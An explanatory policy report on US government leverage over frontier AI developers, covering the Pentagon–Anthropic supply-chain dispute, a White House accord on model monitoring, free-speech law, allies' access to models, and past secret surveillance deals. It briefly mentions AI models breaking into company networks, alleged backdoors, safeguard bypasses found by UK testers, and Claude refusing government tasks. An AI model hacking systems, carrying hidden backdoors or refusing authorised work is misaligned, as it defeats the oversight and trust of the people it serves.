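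Congress has extended the law for short periods since its original end date of 30 September 2025. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension expires on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035. *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (MeriTalk) describes a letter of 1 November in which 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision.

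The obstacle is the Senate, where a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed 50 to 46 in July over the bill's cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the protections lapse, GOLD EAGLE could still operate, but companies would have more reason to withhold information.

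### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Under an order Trump signed the same day, the administration officially uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord mainly covers how developers supervise their models, and it followed a summer in which AI models broke into real companies' networks.

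Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use to detect dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it independently, and a board committee will oversee both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different checks.

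The accord does not cover customers or launch dates, but it could affect access indirectly, because an auditor's finding would give a developer a reason, independent of any request from officials, to postpone a model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and that private plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Competition law may therefore discourage the companies from discussing launch dates with each other, even if the government would like them to.

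On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of them runs ONCD, the NSA or the Commerce Department, the offices most involved in deciding who got Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. They have 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

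The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to a White House statement that CNA reported, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance. The accord may become law "over time", according to its text, but for now a company that misses these dates would break a public promise but not the law.

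## What other powers does a government have, and what limits them?

Besides export controls, the US government can order a company to serve it first, block dealings with foreigners in an emergency, set conditions on what it buys, and shut a supplier out of defence work. In early 2026 it threatened or used three of these powers against Anthropic in a dispute over whether the government could make the company drop its own limits on military use of its models. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute, one for Anthropic and one for the government. The export order in June instead restricted who could use a model.

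### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The act lets the president require a company to fill an order ahead of other customers' orders if he finds the order necessary or appropriate for national defence. The company generally cannot turn down such a priority order if it is able to do the work. The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders for military equipment. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients.

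An order of this kind could give the government priority over other customers for a developer's new model or computing capacity. It is less clear whether the act could change what the developer sells. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to compel the company to provide its models without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not do so, and no court has decided whether the act would have allowed it.

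The government could argue that it was ordering a product Anthropic already made. The disputed limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so dropping them would have required no engineering. Anthropic could reply that the act's regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Its case would be stronger if the model itself refused a task, because the government would then be ordering Anthropic to train a different model.

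The act also lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one without new legislation. The public might learn little from the reports, because the act forbids officials to publish information that a company asks to keep confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

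### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have mostly used the act for sanctions, but for years they also used it to keep export controls in force after the export-control law had lapsed.

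Under this act, a president could stop a developer from serving a Korean telecoms company, but probably not an American bank. The president could also make developers identify their customers. In January 2021, Trump used the act to order a rule requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, and the Commerce Department proposed one three years later. If a similar rule had covered AI developers, Anthropic might have been able to cut off only foreign users in June 2026.

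Congress has exempted "informational materials," such as books and films, from the act. In 2020 two federal judges relied on such exceptions to block Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers qualify as informational materials. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that a president's power to "regulate" imports under it does not include imposing tariffs.

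### Buying on conditions

The government can set terms as a customer without an emergency. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A law-firm article on Mondaq (2026) describes proposed terms that would give the government similar freedom with all the AI tools it buys. These terms were still a proposal in the summer.

A developer can avoid these terms by giving up the contract, which is easier for a company with many private customers than it was for the satellite firms of 2001. The government has wide but not unlimited freedom to choose its suppliers. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits when officials can end a contractor's work because of what the contractor has said. Judges weigh that protection against the government's interests as a buyer.

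### The Pentagon dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, and the Pentagon began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human involvement. Officials did not seem worried by these limits at first. With the limits in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

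That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

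Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful operations, because commanders need to know before a mission whether the software will do what they ask. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to particular operations, and that a model that makes mistakes in choosing targets also endangers the mission.

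On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first would treat the company as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

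At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal notice of the designation arrived on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

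Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Anthropic was the first US company to be publicly designated in this way.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and each had to be challenged in a different court. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. Section 4713 of the procurement code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might deny, disrupt or manipulate a system.

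The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He added that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic replied that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. It also argued that the government had punished it for its opinions without first letting it respond. At the hearing in Washington, its lawyer said the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

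In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that nothing in that law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

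The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" of financial loss to one company (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would prevent the model from doing authorised work.

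The majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, even though the government no longer claimed that the company could alter an installed copy. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the court cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

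The two laws' different wording explains much of the split between the courts, but not their disagreement about free speech. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for arguing in public. The D.C. Circuit thought the company was excluded because it refused a contract term, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), on a conservative opinion site. Hegseth did tie his deadline to the contract, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But the memo's complaints about the press, and the posts calling Anthropic arrogant and "radical left", are hard to explain as worries about software. Michael's email also suggests that the Pentagon still wanted to buy from Anthropic just after calling it a threat.

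The D.C. ruling could affect other developers because they also train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for creating uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively reaches every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the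 case because it had overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the D.C. ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The dispute has shown that the government can make a refusal very expensive, but not that it can direct how a developer's model is used, since Anthropic still had not agreed to either of the two uses.

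### Is an AI model speech?

A licence requirement is most vulnerable under the First Amendment if releasing a model counts as speech. Requiring permission to speak is a "prior restraint", which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards.

The best-known case on software is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and learned that he needed an export licence to publish its source code. He sued, and in 1996 a district judge held that source code is speech. In 1999 a three-judge appeals panel agreed, two to one, and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, but its ruling did not cover object code, the version meant for machines. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they could. The opinion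 is therefore influential but not binding. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, and that decision still stands.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights resemble object code because a person who reads them learns almost nothing. But a digital recording of a song is also a file of unreadable numbers, and the law protects it because of what a listener hears when it is played. A developer could argue the same about weights and the text they produce. No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects weights.

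Mark and Scher think the law probably protects text that people use a model to write, but gives the model no speech rights of its own. Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Even if models are speech, a law requiring a licence to release them might be constitutional. Mark and Scher say that classifying AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to treat a licence for releasing models as an administrative restraint instead, which is acceptable if the procedure protects the applicant. The usual protections come from a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must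 decide quickly and justify the ban, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly.

Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and call licensing sound policy, so they may be somewhat optimistic about its chances. But a carefully written law could provide these protections. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would do badly by this standard, because its licence requirement had no end date and Congress had barred most court review of such decisions.

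### When does a request become a threat?

Officials might try to persuade companies to do what the First Amendment would not let them order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, said that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but may not threaten those companies in order to punish or suppress the group's views.

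Judges distinguish an official's persuasion from coercion by asking whether a reasonable person would have heard a threat. They consider four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, how the listener understood the message, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

The evidence of coercion in OpenAI's June 2026 case is mixed. The two White House offices that asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 had no power to issue an order like the one Anthropic had just received, but Lutnick did, and he spoke to Altman that week, so the factor of power points towards coercion. How OpenAI understood the request is less clear, because the company said publicly that complying was the best path to a broad release. The wording of the request is not public, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. OpenAI had just seen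 Anthropic receive an order, so an official would hardly have needed to mention the possibility of another, but a judge would probably want more evidence than the timing.

The case could be stronger for a later request, because BIS has since said that it could restrict the model of a developer that skips the voluntary review. A company that hears from the White House now knows that refusing might lead to such a restriction.

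*Vullo* has a more basic weakness as a defence for AI companies. It protects people from officials who want to suppress their views, but the officials who approached OpenAI were reportedly worried about hacking. OpenAI would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, and even then a limit on what software can do is easier for the government to defend than a limit on an opinion. *Vullo* fits the Pentagon dispute better. Lin cited the case when she rejected the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms involved no speech. No court has decided whether a safety-related request to hold back a model can count as coercion.

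Anyone who sues the government must also have standing, meaning a personal stake that a court can do something about. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that two states and five social media users lacked standing to sue federal officials who they said had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the users could not show that the officials had caused the removals. To get a court order against further pressure, they also had to show that officials were likely to cause more removals in the near future, and they could not.

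OpenAI could show that the request had delayed its product, but it had little reason to sue officials whose goodwill it wanted. A customer shut out of the preview would have had a harder case, though with better evidence than the users in *Murthy*, because OpenAI had publicly attributed the limited launch to the government. Once the 13-day preview ended, the customer would also have needed to show that officials were likely to deny it access to another model. A standing review process makes that more plausible, but a customer cannot easily prove who is on a list that neither the government nor OpenAI publishes.

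### Acting without Congress

An agency also needs a law that gives it the power it claims. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power stations away from coal under a vaguely worded law. In 2024 the Court told judges to interpret such laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

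Mark and Scher conclude that the government would need new legislation before it could license AI models. The same reasoning could also rule out a broad use of older laws. If BIS claimed that every foreigner's question to a chatbot was an export, it would gain power over services with hundreds of millions of users, under a law that never mentions chatbots. The government could reply with Justice Brett Kavanaugh's argument that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security, because Congress usually means to give presidents room to act there. The full Supreme Court has not adopted his view, and no court has applied the doctrine to the release of an AI model.

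A licensing law would also take time to pass and more time to carry out, and Mark and Scher worry that normal rule-making is too slow for AI. An official can avoid both problems by asking a company to wait. The official claims no legal power in doing so, so a court cannot strike down the request for lacking a legal basis.

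## What do other governments do, and what does US control mean for them?

Other governments can keep a frontier model off their own markets, but they cannot make an American company supply one. In September 2026, for example, reporters revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, Britain's testing body, until the US government had tested them.

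### The request about British testers

The White House asked for a US review of AI models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

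Until then, UK AISI had unusually good access. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

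Anthropic broke this pattern with its next model, Mythos 5.1. It released the model on 1 September only to a set of American organisations, and wrote that it was working with the US government to add more partners at home and abroad. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was the first developer to keep a major model from UK AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

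Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as arguing that the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

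The British tests of Astra are consistent with the official's claim of a standing policy that American testers go first, because British testers could have followed them before the public launch. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, nevertheless describes the request as a change of policy. Anthropic's conduct doesn't settle whether the policy was new, because a list of only American users would have excluded UK AISI even if nobody had mentioned British testers.

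Security is a fairly weak reason for making UK AISI wait. Testing by a British government laboratory doesn't reduce the time American defenders have to prepare, unless the laboratory leaks what it learns or British spies use the model to look for flaws in American systems. The official's remark about American companies may better explain the wait. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of testing bodies could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

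Making UK AISI wait also reduces safety. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If UK AISI receives a model two days before launch, it may still find a weakness, but the developer will have little time to fix it. The public would also lose information, because UK AISI publishes many of its results. Members of Congress were already asking in August why the American centre had stopped publishing its own, according to the Associated Press.

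On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some of which took place at a gathering King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland.

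Access to Gemini is poor evidence of a reversal, since the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not list all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it was unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI was still cooperating. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

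### What allies lose when access stops

Americans and foreigners lost access to Anthropic's models at the same time in June, but American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the launch, following months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Allied governments had little influence over the outcome in June. Four days after the shutdown, a member of the House of Lords asked whether Washington would lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister replied that Britain was in touch with the US government but it was not for her to discuss American export decisions. Another member called Britain's growing dependence on US companies in health, education and security a "critical vulnerability".

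A foreign customer cannot remove this risk by signing up with a second American developer, because the same US officials can restrict both. Running the model in a European data centre does not remove it either if the developer still controls the accounts, because it must obey US law wherever its servers are.

Open-weight models protect a customer from a cutoff, but they trail closed models and many of them are Chinese. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models "for obvious reasons". A Chinese model could have been trained to misbehave in ways that are hard to detect. But a hospital that needs its software to keep working might reasonably prefer an older open model it has tested to a better American one that could be cut off overnight. It could also use the American model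 day to day and keep the open one as a backup.

### How allies have responded

Britain has mostly tried to stay close to the United States while building up parts of its own industry. In June the government said it was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign" AI, meaning capabilities under British control, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for AI hardware. The minister told the Lords that the aim was to make technology that other countries could not do without. If this works, it would give Britain something to bargain with, but it would not replace a model that Britain had lost access to.

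Lord Tarassenko wanted Britain to train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using national data such as the BBC's. A model on that budget could be useful for public services, but it would be unlikely to match Mythos at finding software flaws, the kind of ability the United States has restricted.

In October the British government announced £120 million more for UK AISI, the same amount for its fund for British AI companies, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) gives these sums in euros, but its dollar conversion matches pounds. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits save Britain money but make the new laboratory depend on access that the US government could cut off.

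Other countries are trying to strengthen their position by working together. In October, 20 countries and the EU jointly called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain did not sign, but in November it agreed with Norway to explore cooperation on computing, defence and AI testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

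Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to agree a "pact" on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, notes that he would need both the United States and China. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A group without the United States could share test results and computing power, but its members would still have to ask American companies for the best models.

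### What controls do other states have?

Britain, the EU and China all have some control over AI models, but for different purposes.

| Control | Main aim | Can the state enforce it? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing of new models | Safety and security | No | Many results, but not the detailed testing terms |
| UK investment screening | National security | Yes | The law and short notices of final orders |
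| EU rules on general-purpose models | Safety, including public security | Yes | The rules, but few of the companies' reports |
| Chinese approval of public AI services | Content | Yes | The rules and the approved services, but not the reviews |
| Chinese technology export licences | National security and industrial policy | Yes | The restricted technologies, but few decisions |
| Chinese travel advice to AI staff | Protecting secrets | Unclear | Press reports |

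#### The United Kingdom

In a ministerial answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan said that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, all by voluntary agreement. During the June debate, a member of the Lords said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before release, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister in that debate confirmed the tests but did not address that claim. She also declined to promise UK AISI a legal power to delay launches, saying that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI in their own sectors.

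When testing is voluntary, governments have reason to stay on good terms with developers, which can create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research-funding agency. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan how the government would manage the conflict. Parliament has also had trouble questioning UK AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when members were away.

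Investment screening is stronger but applies to different transactions. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before taking a large stake in certain British companies, including some AI developers. Ministers can block a deal, attach conditions or undo it later. They can also intervene when someone acquires technology without buying the company. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese firm. They could probably use the same power to stop a British developer from selling its weights abroad. The Act came too late to apply to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory, and it does not help Britain obtain a model from an American company.

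In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said the government would look at reporting rules for serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

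#### The European Union

The EU has the broadest published powers over frontier models. Its AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

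To check this, the Commission can first request documents, which could include details of how a developer protects its weights. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, through an API or other means such as access to source code. It can then require a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

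These powers depend on the developer offering its model in Europe. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission probably could not demand to test it. A US restriction can therefore put the most dangerous models beyond the reach of the EU's safety rules. The Commission's power to withdraw a model doesn't help either, because withdrawal would leave Europeans with even less access.

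The EU's AI Act and the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with it are both public. Companies that follow the code give the Commission detailed safety reports, but the public sees at most a summary because the law protects trade secrets and security information. The Act leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems used only for military purposes, so a French or German agreement with a developer about military use could fall outside it.

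#### China

China mainly controls the content that AI services provide to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules ban content that threatens state power or national security, and require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register.

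A 2024 technical standard explains how companies should test their models. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The regulator's public list of approved services had about 300 entries by the end of 2024.

These rules do not cover models that a company only uses internally or offers abroad. China has a separate list of technologies that need an export licence. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. Chinese companies still publish the weights of strong models, including Kimi K3. If Beijing stopped this, other countries would gradually lose much of their protection against an American cutoff.

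China also seems to restrict travel by people who know how to build the models. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. US deemed-export rules address a similar risk but are public, while the Chinese instruction became known only because people told a newspaper about it.

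## How have secret arrangements between governments and companies come to light?

Most of the secret arrangements described below came to light because somebody leaked documents or an official inquiry obtained them. Exposure took between four and nearly seventy years. All the arrangements involved spying on communications, although the longest-lasting one began as an agreement about who could buy the best cipher machines.

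### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American telegraph companies had to show international messages to military censors. As the war ended in August 1945, the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' telegrams, so it sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies for copies. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, describes what followed.

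An ITT official refused to allow the copying. Western Union agreed to it unless the Attorney General ruled that it was illegal. The Army's representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out, and ITT's president agreed on the same condition. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, but executives went ahead, apparently after officials gave them the assurances they wanted. In December 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors.

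In 1948 Forrestal's office tried to make the arrangement legal. A Senate committee approved an amendment in closed session, but some members objected, and officials let the bill die because they did not want senators to debate it in public. The companies asked for new assurances in 1949 and apparently did not ask again after that.

In 1946 only two or three people at RCA and at Western Union knew about SHAMROCK, according to an Army letter. Many employees of the NSA, which inherited the programme in 1952, knew about it, but only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it. Louis Tordella, the deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had been told. In February 1968 a vice-president of Western Union International discovered the NSA's microfilm machine in his company's transmission room. When another official asked the NSA's courier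 about it, the courier replied that he was from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement.

The programme also grew without the companies' knowledge. At first the NSA wanted the coded telegrams of foreign targets. Once RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape in the 1960s, the agency could search them by computer for Americans on its watch lists, including civil-rights and anti-war activists. The companies never asked what the NSA was doing with the tapes. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month.

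In May 1975, the Church Committee learned from another inquiry's papers that the CIA had provided cover for an NSA operation copying telegrams in New York. The Defense Secretary ended the operation, known as SHAMROCK, on 15 May, partly because the risk of exposure had increased. Newspapers published parts of the story that summer, and in November Senator Frank Church read the committee's findings in public over the executive branch's objections.

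None of the companies in SHAMROCK could find a written agreement. The Church Committee (1975) reported that they had decided from the start not to keep documents. The NSA assured the committee that it had examined everything it held on SHAMROCK, but in March 1976 it produced another file, which a lower-level employee had been keeping. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives a month later. An honest search may therefore find nothing even when an arrangement exists.

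### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Its customers did not know that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's intelligence agency, had bought the company and rigged many of its machines so that their codes were easy to break. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a joint investigation by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, revealed the arrangement, using leaked copies of the two agencies' internal histories.

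In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, made a handshake deal over dinner in Washington with his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his most sophisticated machines only to countries that the United States approved, and other countries would get older, weaker ones. In return, he would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales. In 1960 the CIA paid Hagelin $855,000 to renew the deal, and by 1967 he was selling a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

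The secret became harder to keep when the agencies took over the company. In June 1970 they signed a memo of their deal in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. But Crypto AG soon had more than 250 employees, and its engineers kept noticing weaknesses that their managers would not let them fix. Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a syndicated copy of the Post's article, reports that the chief executive fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Frutiger had apparently repaired the Syrians' machines.

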